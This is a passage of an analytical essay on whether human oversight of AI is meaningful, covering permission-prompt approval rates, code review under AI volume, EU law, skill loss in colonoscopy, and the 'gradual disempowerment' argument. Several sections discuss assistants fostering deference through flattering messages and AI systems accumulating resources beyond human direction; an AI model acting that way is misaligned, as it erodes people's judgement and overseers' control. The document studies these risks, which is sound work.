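People don't always defer to a machine, at least when they have other information about the case. Sterz and colleagues cite cases in which people noticed a system's mistakes, including a 2020 study of a child maltreatment hotline by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova. The hotline's risk tool had been showing some incorrect scores in everyday use. Staff were less likely to follow the tool when the score was wrong, even though overriding it required a supervisor's approval.

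### A planted error in 1,053 sessions

Claude Code, a product of the AI company Anthropic, writes and runs software on a developer's behalf and can ask permission before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval.

The 97% is ambiguous in the same way as the Polish figure, because most commands are probably safe and a plan contains more to disagree with. Anthropic therefore hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, once in each session, replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew they were taking part in an evaluation but not what it measured. Only 143 (13.6%) rejected the command. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

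There is reason for caution, because Anthropic published the results to justify a change to its product, and the testers worked in an artificial environment where a mistake couldn't damage anything of theirs. People may be more careful with their own projects. On the other hand, the testers knew that somebody was assessing them, and the command was meant to be obvious. I think the decline over a session is the most informative result, because it fits the idea that repeated requests wear down attention and is harder to explain if the testers never cared.

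Anthropic gave the same commands to an automated check, which blocked 937 of them, or 89%. The testers caught only 6 of the commands that the check allowed. If people who behaved like the testers had also reviewed every command, the share of dangerous commands stopped would have risen from 89% to about 89.6%.

In August 2026 Anthropic made the automated check the default for several of its subscription plans. Claude Code goes back to asking for approval if the check blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Developers see fewer requests and may pay more attention to each. But the check also gains a kind of agenda control, because developers no longer decide on the actions it lets through.

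According to Anthropic's figures, developers gave up a lot of formal authority but very little protection. Many had already stopped using that authority. By June 2026, 62% of users had at some point turned off permission requests or told Claude Code to stop asking about commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions began in a mode that skips approval altogether.

### When human review makes decisions worse

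A person who does intervene may still not improve the result. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2024 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues that combined the findings of more than a hundred studies of people working with AI. According to this description, people and AI together did significantly worse than the better of the two alone. Working together hurt performance on tasks that involved making decisions and improved it on tasks that involved creating something. It also tended to hurt performance when the AI was better than the person and improve it when the AI wasn't.

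Suppose the system is right on 95 files out of 100. The official overrides ten of its recommendations, correcting three errors but reversing seven sound decisions. The final decisions are right on 91 files, four fewer than if she had approved everything. She would have to choose her overrides much better to improve on the system, and this gets harder as the system makes fewer errors.

The meta-analysis compares the human-AI combination with whichever of the two does better alone, so it doesn't show that people do worse with AI than without it. The studies are also older than the systems in use in 2026, which outperform people at more tasks. If the pattern still holds, losses may have become more common. Anthropic's test points in a similar direction, but it counted only dangerous commands, so it couldn't show how often people rejected safe ones.

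An official's influence is separate from her accuracy. The official who spoils seven decisions still affects ten families. Taking away her power to override the system would improve this month's results, but nobody could then object if the system changed for the worse.

### Code review when the volume triples

Approval can become a formality simply because there is too much to approve. Software companies offer good evidence of this because they keep detailed records. Developers usually submit changes to a program as *pull requests*, which colleagues can comment on before accepting.

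*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a company whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of using AI to double the number of accepted pull requests per engineer. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as written by AI. Pull request volume had grown to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, while the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review.

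| Share of pull requests with | Before | By the end |
|---|---|---|
| Any human review | 89% | 68% |
| A human review with a written comment | about 39% | about 21% |
| Human approval without comment | about 50% | about 50% |
| An automated review | about 19% | about 84% |

The median reviewer gave about three reviews with written comments a month throughout, while silent approvals roughly doubled. Since the number of pull requests had tripled, the number with a written human comment must have risen by about two thirds, so the company had more human review than before, but it was spread over far more code.

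A silent approval, like a signature, doesn't show whether anyone reviewed a change closely, because a careful reviewer may have nothing to add. The company's quality measures don't resolve this ambiguity. It accepted about the same share of pull requests as before and later reversed a slightly smaller share of them. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they point out that acceptance is a weak measure of quality once review has become lenient, and that many defects never lead to a reversal. They studied one company with unlimited budgets for AI tools, and it began approving some changes automatically late in the study period.

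Reviewers already seem to have distrusted AI. Pull requests labelled as AI-written received about 9% more human comments after the goal was set, and took about 20% longer to get from first review to acceptance, than others of similar size by the same author in the same month. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis by Zhong and colleagues of 278,790 review conversations, in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review on AI-generated code than on human-written code. In a survey of 239 practitioners, *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) found that most reported less initial trust in AI-written changes, although they may not review the way they say they do. Reviewers can be suspicious of every AI-written change and still run out of time to read them all, and warning the welfare official about automation bias would still leave her only 96 seconds per file.

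Records of review activity can also make human involvement look greater than it is. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by AI agents in public software projects. About 61% had no recorded review, and AI agents alone had reviewed 59% of the rest. People helped review only about 16% of all the pull requests.

In projects that had pull requests from both AI agents and humans, a person took part in reviewing about 30% of the agents' pull requests and 31% of the humans'. However, about 26% of human comments on the agents' work were instructions to an AI tool, such as telling it to fix an error, compared with under 2% of those on human work. Such instructions let people influence the code, but they don't show that anyone has assessed it. When no review is recorded, the person who assigned the task may still have read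 the result beforehand.

### What the law counts as human involvement

Some rights in European law depend on whether human involvement in a decision is real or nominal. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, restricts decisions based "solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It allows exceptions, such as when a law authorises the decision and includes safeguards. Wilson and colleagues worry that most uses of AI will fall outside Article 22 because a human has some part in them. An agency could then avoid the restriction by having a person sign the decision.

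Regulators have tried to keep human approval from becoming a formality. Wilson and colleagues note that the UK's Information Commissioner's Office says "human input needs to be meaningful". The EU's data protection authorities likewise say in their guidelines that token gestures don't count and that the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision.

In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, which calculated how likely people were to repay a loan. Banks used this score when deciding whether to lend. The Court held that producing the score was already an automated decision if the lender drew strongly on it, even though SCHUFA didn't make the lending decision. By the same reasoning, an automated recommendation to refuse housing support might count as the decision, even if an official signs the letter.

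A court would still need to determine how strongly officials draw on the recommendation. The results of a planted-error test would be much better evidence of this than the override rate.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act addresses the design of the system. It requires providers of high-risk AI, which includes systems that public authorities use to assess eligibility for benefits, to make effective human oversight possible. Where appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

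- understand the system's capacities and limits and monitor its operation
- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output
- interrupt the system safely

Sterz and colleagues compared a nearly final text of the Act with their four conditions. They found that the list covers causal power, epistemic access and self-control fairly well but includes little about the overseer's intentions. The list also mentions understanding a system's output but not its input. Another article of the Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

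These duties aren't yet in force. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amending law of July 2026 moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefit decisions and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

Even then, a gap would remain, because Article 14 mostly concerns what overseers are *able* to do. An agency could buy a well-designed system, train the welfare official to use it and then give her three hundred files a day, and she would still be able to reject any of them. Whether this arrangement breaks the law would depend on how courts and standards bodies interpret "effective". Gaube and colleagues warn that such requirements are hard to turn into testable criteria.

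### Whether oversight rules do harm

Ben Green reviewed 41 policy documents on human oversight of government algorithms and argued in 2022 that such rules can make matters worse. They assume that people can oversee algorithms, which the evidence doesn't support. As quoted by Wilson and colleagues, he concluded that the rules "legitimize the use of flawed and unaccountable algorithms in government". An agency can defend a faulty system it couldn't otherwise have defended by pointing to the official who signs off, and it can blame that official if something goes wrong. Wilson and colleagues use the word *humanwashing* for talk of a "human in the loop" that makes a system sound safer without explaining what the human does.

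Sterz and colleagues reply that the evidence on oversight is mixed, and that people shouldn't give up on oversight before defining what would make it effective. A clear definition would also help critics, who could then show exactly which condition an agency had failed to meet. A practical argument for requiring a signature is that without this rule, an agency can remove the official altogether, leaving nobody in a position to regain the influence she lost.

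The two sides are closer than they seem, because Green also wanted agencies to show that people can oversee a system before the law relies on them to do so. A definition like the one in Sterz and colleagues would specify what agencies need to show. I find Green's criticism convincing against any rule that an agency can satisfy with a signature alone, but much less so against a rule that makes the agency publish how many planted errors its officials catch. An agency that reported 10 out of 100 would struggle to present its official as a safeguard. Such a rule would require money and staff time. Agencies might also plant easy errors to improve their figures, so an outside auditor would have to choose the test files.

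### The people the decision is about

Even an official who meets all four conditions may leave the family with no influence over the decision. Ji (2026), in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, observes that research on human oversight usually focuses on the professional who uses the system and pays less attention to whether the person being judged can understand, question and reshape the decision. If the official catches every error, the family is well served, but that depends on her diligence and may not depend on anything the family says.

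Research on *recourse*, which studies what a person could change to get a different decision, comes closer to the family's position. In a refusal letter, the agency might explain that the family would qualify if it provided three more months of payslips. This gives the family some influence if it can get the payslips before the eviction. Ji objects that recourse usually starts from a target that somebody else has fixed. The family can try to meet the agency's definition of need but can't challenge it.

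Much of Ji's argument concerns life choices, such as which career to pursue, where people may not yet know what they want. A family facing eviction has a narrower problem. It knows what it wants, but it needs a way to put new facts or objections in front of somebody who can act on them in time. The agency could test this too, by submitting appeals on behalf of fictitious families, some with decisive new evidence and some with none. If both kinds succeeded equally often, the content of the appeals would be making no difference, even if the official had read the original files carefully.

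## Choosing to defer to AI

Many people hand decisions to AI willingly. A welfare official may be relieved to stop reading three hundred files a day, and a family facing eviction may ask a chatbot to write its appeal and send it without reading it. If nobody forced them, it isn't obvious that they have lost any power.

*Delegation* means handing a decision to another while keeping the practical ability to inspect it and take it back. *Deference* means following advice without judging it, and *dependence* means being unable to do otherwise. Deference and dependence can occur separately. An official who knows the housing rules but signs whatever the system recommends is deferring, though he could decide without it. A patient may depend on the only specialist in her region and still question everything the specialist tells her.

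A patient who agrees to surgery usually can't judge where the surgeon should cut or perform the operation herself, and once she is under anaesthetic, she can't change her mind. But she chose the operation, she could have asked for a second opinion, and she will be awake again in a few hours. She depends more on surgeons in general than on this one, and other surgeons can judge his work.

An investor who buys an index fund, which holds the shares in a market index, doesn't judge any of the companies. She can sell on any trading day and could pick shares herself, so she has delegated without becoming dependent. But she normally gives up the votes attached to the shares, which the fund's managers cast instead. Her holding would almost never decide a shareholder vote, but when millions of investors make the same choice, a few managers gain a lot of voting power.

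A minister who can no longer follow her department's briefs might have an AI system summarise them and recommend decisions. She can reject any recommendation, and she could order the department to stop using the system tomorrow. But she doesn't know when to reject one, and if her civil servants can't follow the briefs either, nobody could do the work without the system. She has formally only delegated the work, but she now depends on the system. A patient can give up a say over her own body, but a minister decides on behalf of citizens. Her willingness to defer doesn't show that they have agreed to it, just as the welfare official's relief doesn't show that the families have.

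### Consent as a use of power

Suppose the official chooses each morning whether to assess the day's files herself or leave them to the system. By Dahl's measure, she has influence because a different choice would have led to different decisions. If she spends the time she saves on difficult cases, she may achieve more of what she wants. A rule against delegating would take an option away from her. On this view, choosing to delegate is a use of power, and anyone who objects to it in principle would also have to object to patients letting surgeons make decisions for them during an operation.

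An official who chooses to defer to an AI exercises her power in making that choice, but she can also use it up, just as a man who sells his house exercises his rights over it and afterwards has none. Her consent can show that nobody overrode her without showing that she still has influence, so people can lose relevance even when they hand over decisions willingly.

Her consent may also mean less than it seems to. She may agree to leave routine refusals to the system without realising that in two years she will have forgotten the rules. The system may have shaped her wish to defer by sending flattering messages that convinced her that her judgement adds nothing. If taking the work back would mean clearing a backlog of several thousand files, her continued agreement is weak evidence that she still prefers the arrangement.

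Sensible choices can also add up to an outcome nobody would have chosen. Suppose ten neighbouring cities each stop training people to assess claims, because any one of them could hire assessors from the others in an emergency. Each choice is reasonable as long as the other cities keep training, but once all ten have stopped, there is nobody left to hire. The official could make the same mistake on her own if she agreed fifty times to let the system handle one more type of claim, without ever considering whether it should handle all fifty.

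Better consent would meet most of these objections. An agency could warn officials about skills they may lose and ask them to renew the arrangement each year. These steps wouldn't help the ten cities, because even a well-informed council controls only its own choice.

### A study of 1.5 million conversations

Research can partly answer whether people hand over decisions thoughtfully. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,499,397 randomly sampled consumer conversations with Anthropic's assistant, Claude, between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers were at Anthropic when they wrote it, and the other two also worked on *Gradual Disempowerment*.

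They call a person *situationally disempowered* to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgements aren't authentically hers, or her actions don't fit her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince her that the forest is scrubland, pressure her into putting economic needs first, or draft a public comment that misstates her view.

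Disempowerment in this sense is different from losing influence. A prisoner with very little influence could be empowered if he understood his situation and acted on his values. Someone who couldn't manage without an assistant might also count as empowered if the assistant served her values well. Sharma and colleagues don't treat deference as a harm in itself, since adults sometimes choose to give others authority over them. They are more concerned about deference without informed consent or safeguards.

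Conversations rarely reveal a person's deeper values, so the study mostly measured the *potential* for disempowerment. A doctor could disempower a patient because she controls his prescriptions and shapes his understanding of his illness, even if she never misuses her position.

The AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 discarded conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones. A stronger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the remaining 110,233 as none, mild, moderate or severe. It rated asking "should I send this now?" about a minor matter as mild, and handing over many decisions in different parts of life as severe.

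The researchers compared the stronger model's ratings with human ones on 50 conversations. The ratings matched exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time. The 96% figure is less impressive than it may seem, because a rater who always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe". In a separate test, the first model wrongly discarded about 12% of conversations with moderate or severe potential.

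| What the conversation could distort | Severe potential | Moderate or severe potential | Signs that distortion occurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | 0.076% | about 0.5% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | 0.01% to 0.1% | about 0.5% | none found |
| Actions | 0.01% to 0.1% | about 0.9% | 0.018% |

The figures for moderate or severe potential come from dividing the number of conversations the researchers grouped for closer study by the total number of conversations in the sample. About one conversation in 1,300 had severe potential to distort beliefs. If there were 100 million conversations a day, that would be about 76,000 daily.

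At the moderate level and above, people most often handed over actions. Some asked Claude to write complete romantic messages and say when to send them, then came back for the next one. People usually asked for this kind of direction and rarely pushed back. A few sent messages Claude had drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". They had agreed to each step, but apparently without knowing how they would feel about the result. Most people who adopted false beliefs expressed no regret.

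The frequency of moderate or severe disempowerment potential varied widely by subject. It appeared in about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those on society and culture and on health and wellness, and less than 1% of those on software development, which made up about 40% of use. Disempowerment potential was also more common when people seemed vulnerable or reliant on Claude.

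Sharma and colleagues studied change over time using more than 500,000 conversations from late 2024 to late 2025 that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down. The share with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment rose, most sharply around June 2025, but stayed below 10%. People were discussing high-risk subjects more often, although the share also rose within those subjects. The rise roughly coincided with the release of two new Claude models, but it took several months. Another possibility is that newer models made fewer basic mistakes, so fewer people left ratings to complain about them and personal conversations became a larger part of the data. The researchers couldn't determine the cause.

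Users gave conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential a thumbs up more often than average. They gave well below average ratings to conversations in which they seemed to have acted against their own values, partly because regret was one of the signs used to identify those conversations. The higher ratings fit the assumption in Oberman's reliance model that dependence raises approval, but they don't test it, because people who want reassurance may rate any answer generously.

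Developers often train assistants with a preference model, which scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. The researchers tested one on 360 artificial conversations designed to get an assistant to take over a decision. Selecting the highest-scoring answer from as many as 32 didn't change the rate of disempowering answers much. Training with that preference model therefore wouldn't strongly encourage an assistant to foster deference, but it wouldn't stop the assistant from doing so either.

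### From private conversations to public influence

A conversation log doesn't show what the person would or could have done without the assistant. Someone who answers "perfect" may have weighed a draft carefully or barely read it. The study looked at each conversation separately, so it couldn't track how a person's reliance grew over a year. People who never noticed a harm, or never told Claude about it, are missing from the last column of the table. All the conversations were with Claude, and other assistants may have different users and habits.

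Sharma and colleagues suggest how such conversations could contribute to a loss of influence across society. Before people compete with fully autonomous AI, they will probably compete with other people who use AI assistants. If work done with an assistant were cheaper and faster but reflected different values from the same people's unassisted work, firms and audiences would choose it, and important work would gradually drift away from what people value.

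For this to happen, distortion has to be common in important work and push in one direction. The December data offer little support for the first condition, because the potential was highest in private life and lowest in software development. The second matters because scattered errors tend to cancel out. If an assistant misled 3,000 voters at random, an election result might barely change, but if it moved all 3,000 from one candidate to the other, the margin would shift by 6,000 votes. A consistent push is more plausible when millions of people consult the same model. Sharma and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Jakesch and colleagues in which writing with an opinionated model shifted the opinions people expressed in the text.

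The study also accepts that the scenario in *Gradual Disempowerment* could occur without much situational disempowerment. People who see their situation clearly and act on their own values can still lose influence if institutions stop needing them. The study is therefore better evidence about how carefully people hand over private decisions than about their influence over institutions.

### Whether people lose the skill to decide alone

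Medicine provides a more direct test of whether people become dependent on AI, because hospitals can compare how doctors perform with and without it. In a colonoscopy, an endoscopist uses a camera to look for adenomas, bowel growths that can become cancerous. AI tools highlight suspicious spots on the screen. A standard measure of quality is the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopist finds at least one adenoma.

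Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021 and used it only on certain days. They compared examinations done without AI in the three months before the tool's introduction and the three months after. The 19 endoscopists had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% of 795 examinations to 22.4% of 648, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference.

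The design can't establish that AI caused the drop. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, and the centres took more patients from their waiting lists, so the later patients may have differed in ways the researchers couldn't adjust for. The number of advanced adenomas found per examination didn't change. Zhou (2025), appraising the study in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, notes that it lacked data on how long endoscopists took to withdraw the camera, which can strongly affect what they find.

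AI-assisted examinations found adenomas in only 25.3% of patients, which was also below the rate before AI was introduced, though that difference could be due to chance. If AI normally helps, the later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas. Budzyń and colleagues suggest another possibility, that unaided performance did fall and earlier trials overstated AI's benefit by comparing AI-assisted examinations with those of endoscopists whose unaided performance had already declined.

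Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) found no lasting loss of skill in a later trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. They followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. They recorded the share of colonoscopies in which the endoscopists found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

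| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven less experienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Neither group's rate changed significantly between the first and last phases. But the confidence interval for the experienced group includes a fall to about 23%. AI also didn't help the experienced endoscopists find more polyps, so they may never have relied on it enough to lose any skill. The less experienced endoscopists were still learning during the trial, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

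The Polish study tested endoscopists who were still using AI on other days, whereas the Norwegian trial tested them after AI was no longer available. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade once people stop using the tool. If so, the official might soon recover her judgement by going back to reading files.

A three-year study in Japan by Okumura and colleagues also found that unaided detection did not decline. *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter about that study, points out that examinations without AI found invasive cancer at more than twice the rate of examinations with it. The letter proposes that AI distracts endoscopists with trivial growths. If so, a tool could affect what experts look for without lowering their overall detection rate.

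There is stronger evidence that AI can stop people from acquiring a skill in the first place. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) describes an experiment in which 354 people worked on 15 fraction problems, some with an AI assistant that would give them the answer. The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and set three more problems. People who had used it did worse and gave up more readily.

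The effect of AI help on people's skills depends a lot on how they use it. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) reports that unrestricted AI improved school pupils' results in mathematics practice but lowered their later results without AI, while an AI tutor designed to guide them largely avoided this harm (Bastani and colleagues, 2025). It also cites a 2024 study by Karny and colleagues that found no later loss of skill. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), people solving logic puzzles asked for more help when it cost them less, and those who asked did worse once the help was removed. Some of them may have asked because they were already struggling.

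These experiments were short and tested learning rather than forgetting. They suggest that experienced officials at the welfare office may keep their skills for some time while their replacements never learn them.

### When a handover becomes hard to reverse

Suppose the housing office once had 30 assessors. The AI system now does their work, and only one official can still assess a claim. The city decides to take the work back, and each assessor can train three newcomers a year. The office would have 4 assessors after one year, 16 after two and 64 after three, so it would have fewer than 30 for more than two years. If it had kept ten assessors, it could have 40 within a year. If it had kept none, it couldn't start training until it found an assessor elsewhere.

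Meanwhile, 300 families would apply every day. The office would probably keep using the system even if it was unhappy with the decisions. It would still have the same legal right to switch the system off as when it signed the contract, but it would have gone from delegating decisions to the system to depending on it.

An official who has lost the skill to assess claims may also fail to notice when the system starts denying valid ones. She may then keep consenting to an arrangement she would reject if she still had that skill.

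Not every lost skill has this effect. Sharma and colleagues don't consider people disempowered because they can no longer navigate by the stars but have GPS. Similarly, the office might be able to replace its system with a competitor's, so that it depended on AI but not on one supplier. But it would need somebody who could tell which system was better, and a second system might make the same mistakes. Keeping ten assessors who regularly decide files without help would cost more, but it would allow the office to return to human decisions and give it people able to compare the systems.

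### How AI advice can widen people's options

Giving up AI advice also has drawbacks. Zhou describes a combined analysis of 44 randomised trials in which endoscopists found adenomas in 44.7% of patients when they used AI and 36.7% when they didn't. A Danish trial, *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy*, found a larger gap, 59.1% against 46.6%. But Zhou's own hospital found no significant difference and stopped using its tool. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combined five trials and found that AI helped these groups detect more adenomas, but it found no effect on detection of advanced ones. These results don't show how well trainees will later work alone.

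Suppose AI raises detection by 8 percentage points, but using it lowers endoscopists' unaided detection by 6 points. A hospital would then find more adenomas overall if it used AI in more than 43% of examinations. If the trials had compared AI with endoscopists who had already lost those 6 points, the true gain with AI would be only 2 points, and the threshold would rise to 75%. In both cases the hospital would find the most adenomas by using AI in every examination, which would also leave it most exposed if the tool failed.

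AI advice can also give people influence they never had. A family that doesn't understand the housing rules can barely use its right to appeal. If a chatbot explains the rules and helps write the appeal, the family can challenge a refusal it would otherwise have accepted. The family may depend on the chatbot, but previously it had to find a lawyer or go without an appeal. The same technology could therefore reduce the official's influence over a decision and increase the family's.

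A minister who never fully understood her technical briefs could benefit in the same way if the assistant helps her understand the choice instead of making it for her. *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* cites a 2025 experiment on recommending exercises. People did better on their own after explanations that contrasted one choice with another than after one-sided explanations. Such an assistant could leave the minister with better judgement even if she later stopped using it.

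Even a family that understands the rules and writes an excellent appeal needs somebody at the agency with the authority and a reason to act on it.

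## Whether institutions that stop needing people stop answering to them

An agency has a reason to act on a family's appeal if ignoring it would have consequences for the agency. A court might overrule it, or voters might remove the mayor. Its own staff can also resist. Suppose the welfare office still had 30 assessors, and the city ordered them to refuse everyone with irregular earnings. If the assessors thought the rule was cruel, they could stop work, and the city couldn't process any claims until it gave way or replaced them. An AI system doing their job would apply the new rule immediately.

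The assessors have leverage because the city needs their work. Kulveit and colleagues think that leverage of this kind, spread over millions of workers and taxpayers, does more to keep institutions serving people than anyone notices, since no large society has ever had to manage without it. Their argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* has five steps:

1. Governments, economies and cultures serve people fairly well. This is partly because people vote, buy and complain, and partly because these institutions can't run without human work and cooperation.
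2. AI becomes the more competitive choice in almost every role, so institutions need people less.
3. Votes, purchases and complaints then lose force too.
4. Losses in the economy, the state and culture make one another worse.
5. People eventually lose the means to reverse the process, and the loss becomes permanent.

Kulveit and colleagues add that institutions already reward some behaviour that harms people, and that AI systems may pursue those rewards more effectively than people do.

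### How much people could lose

Kulveit and colleagues describe both *relative disempowerment*, in which people's share of resources and decisions shrinks though they may stay rich, and *absolute disempowerment*, in which people can no longer reliably get what they need to live.

Suppose people now receive all of an economy's output of 100. If output grew to 2,000 and their share fell to 10%, they would have 200, twice what they started with. If their share fell to 1% instead, they would have 20, a fifth of what they started with. People can therefore end up better or worse off as their share shrinks, depending on how much the economy grows.

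Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher who debated the paper online with several of its authors, doubts that people would go hungry. He estimated that feeding everyone costs about 1% of world output today and would take a smaller share of a larger economy. Another participant pointed out that living as comfortably as people do now costs far more than food.

The price of food could also rise. Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, compared people to monkeys who own a valuable forest next to a city. Some have human representatives who sincerely act for them, and some own index funds. But companies keep bidding for the land and the government keeps taxing it, until even the monkeys with index funds have to sell, and then they go broke paying rent. In the same way, a family whose investments doubled would be poorer if AI companies bid the price of land and energy up fivefold. Relative disempowerment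 could become absolute in this way without anyone wishing the family harm, though a government could prevent it by reserving land for people.

### Whether governments look after people they don't need

The first step implies that an institution that needs people less will serve them less well. Governments funded by oil are the closest test of this, because a state that can cover its spending with oil revenue has less reason to tax its citizens, and so less reason to bargain with them.

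In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), Michael Ross compared 113 states between 1971 and 1997 and found that oil exporters tended to be more authoritarian, even outside the Middle East and after he allowed for other differences. He found tentative support for three explanations. Oil governments can weaken demands for democracy by keeping taxes low and spending high, and they can afford larger security forces. Their people are also less likely to move into the industrial and service jobs that tend to make a population push for democracy. Each explanation has a counterpart in a state that lives on taxes from AI companies, uses automated policing and has few people in work.

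In *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011), Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo disputed the finding. Saudi Arabia and Denmark differ in many ways besides oil, so comparing countries can make an older difference look like an effect of oil. Haber and Menaldo instead followed countries over long periods to see whether each became more authoritarian as it relied more on oil and minerals. They found no such tendency, and many of their results suggested that resources had helped democracy.

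Ross and Jørgen Juel Andersen replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the effect of oil changed in the 1970s. Foreign companies had taken much of the profit until a wave of nationalisations gave it to governments, and oil wealth made transitions to democracy less likely only after that. If they are right, AI wouldn't free a government from depending on its taxpayers unless the government owned or taxed the AI companies.

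The dispute is also mostly about why dictatorships survive. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil and has remained one. The research therefore somewhat supports the idea that AI revenue would help unelected governments stay in power, but gives much less support to the idea that it would weaken an established democracy.

States also look after many people whose work they don't need. Governments in rich countries spend heavily on pensioners, most of whom have stopped working. But pensioners vote in large numbers, and the workers who pay for pensions expect to receive their own. Young children and people with severe disabilities are harder to reconcile with Kulveit and colleagues' argument, because many of them neither work nor vote. States protect them largely because other people care about them. Those people have leverage, though, so even this case doesn't show how a state would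 treat a population in which nobody had any.

Being needed doesn't guarantee good treatment. In Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, migrants do most of the work but have almost no political rights, while citizens, whose labour the economy needs much less, receive generous benefits. An employer who can replace any one worker has little reason to listen to her, even if the country depends on workers as a group.

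The economist Tyler Cowen questioned the first step more broadly, asking when humans had ever been in control. The blogger Zvi, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, answered that no single group of people had ever steered events, but that institutions which strayed too far from what people wanted had tended to break down. He accepts that institutions often serve people badly, and that many dictatorships have arisen in states that depended on their people. Even a dictator, though, had to keep his subjects alive and working and avoid provoking a revolt. This argument implies only that needing people limits how badly institutions treat them, so it fits the evidence better than the stronger claim that need makes institutions responsive. Without that limit, a good government could stay good, but people would have less protection from a bad one.

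### Whether firms need people less

Labour's share of income is a rough measure of how much an economy depends on human work. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put it at 53.8% of output in the nonfarm business sector in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947.

AI can't explain most of that decline, because it began decades earlier. In *The Global Decline of the Labor Share* (2014), Loukas Karabarbounis and Brent Neiman traced a worldwide fall back to the early 1980s and attributed about half of it to cheaper investment goods, which economists often credit to computing. So firms seem to replace people when machines get cheaper, as the second step assumes. But workers still receive more than half of income, so the economy is far from being able to do without them.

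A firm can also use AI for most of its output and still need people. If all the human reviewers had stopped work at the software company that He and colleagues studied, the company could have kept writing code but would have had to accept it without human review. But the reviewers' leverage may have shrunk as people reviewed a smaller share of the code.

The labour share measures people's pay, which can differ from their leverage. Thirty badly paid assessors who can halt every claim in the city have more leverage than thirty well-paid consultants whom the city could dismiss tomorrow. The direct way to test how much an institution needs people is to ask how much of its work would continue, and for how long, if they all stayed at home.

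### Whether owners would keep their influence

People who no longer work might still own the companies, land and machines. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of critical notes on the paper, argues that owners would then stay in charge. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. If AI systems do earn wages, copies are cheap to make, so competition may push those wages down to the cost of running a system. If the wages stay high, governments can tax them and give the money to people. Humans as a group would keep their economic power, though most people would have less of it because only a few own much capital.

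Zvi replies that owners won't stay in control of what they own. A company that waits for its owner's approval will lose to one that tells its AI systems to make as much money as possible and leaves them alone. Over time, systems that nobody directs would control more and more resources.

But an owner can give up day-to-day control without giving up the profits. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* argues that someone could compete by letting his AI systems earn money for him without any oversight. Competition rewards him for staying out of decisions, but not obviously for letting the AI systems keep the proceeds. Index-fund investors already give up their votes while still collecting the dividends.

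It is uncertain how long she could go on collecting them. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, Duvenaud compared today's owners to the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution. The aristocrats owned the land, had political connections and could see what was happening, yet most of the new wealth went to other people. English kings once had absolute power and ended up as figureheads. Beren Millidge reaches a similar conclusion in the essay *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment*.

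The aristocrats are a good example of relative disempowerment, since many of them stayed rich while their share of the country's wealth fell. They are a weaker example of people losing out to something that isn't human, because the influence they lost went to industrialists, their workers and eventually a wider electorate. Force, or the threat of it, also played a large part in the kings' loss of power. The execution of Louis XVI of France gave other monarchs a strong reason to share power.

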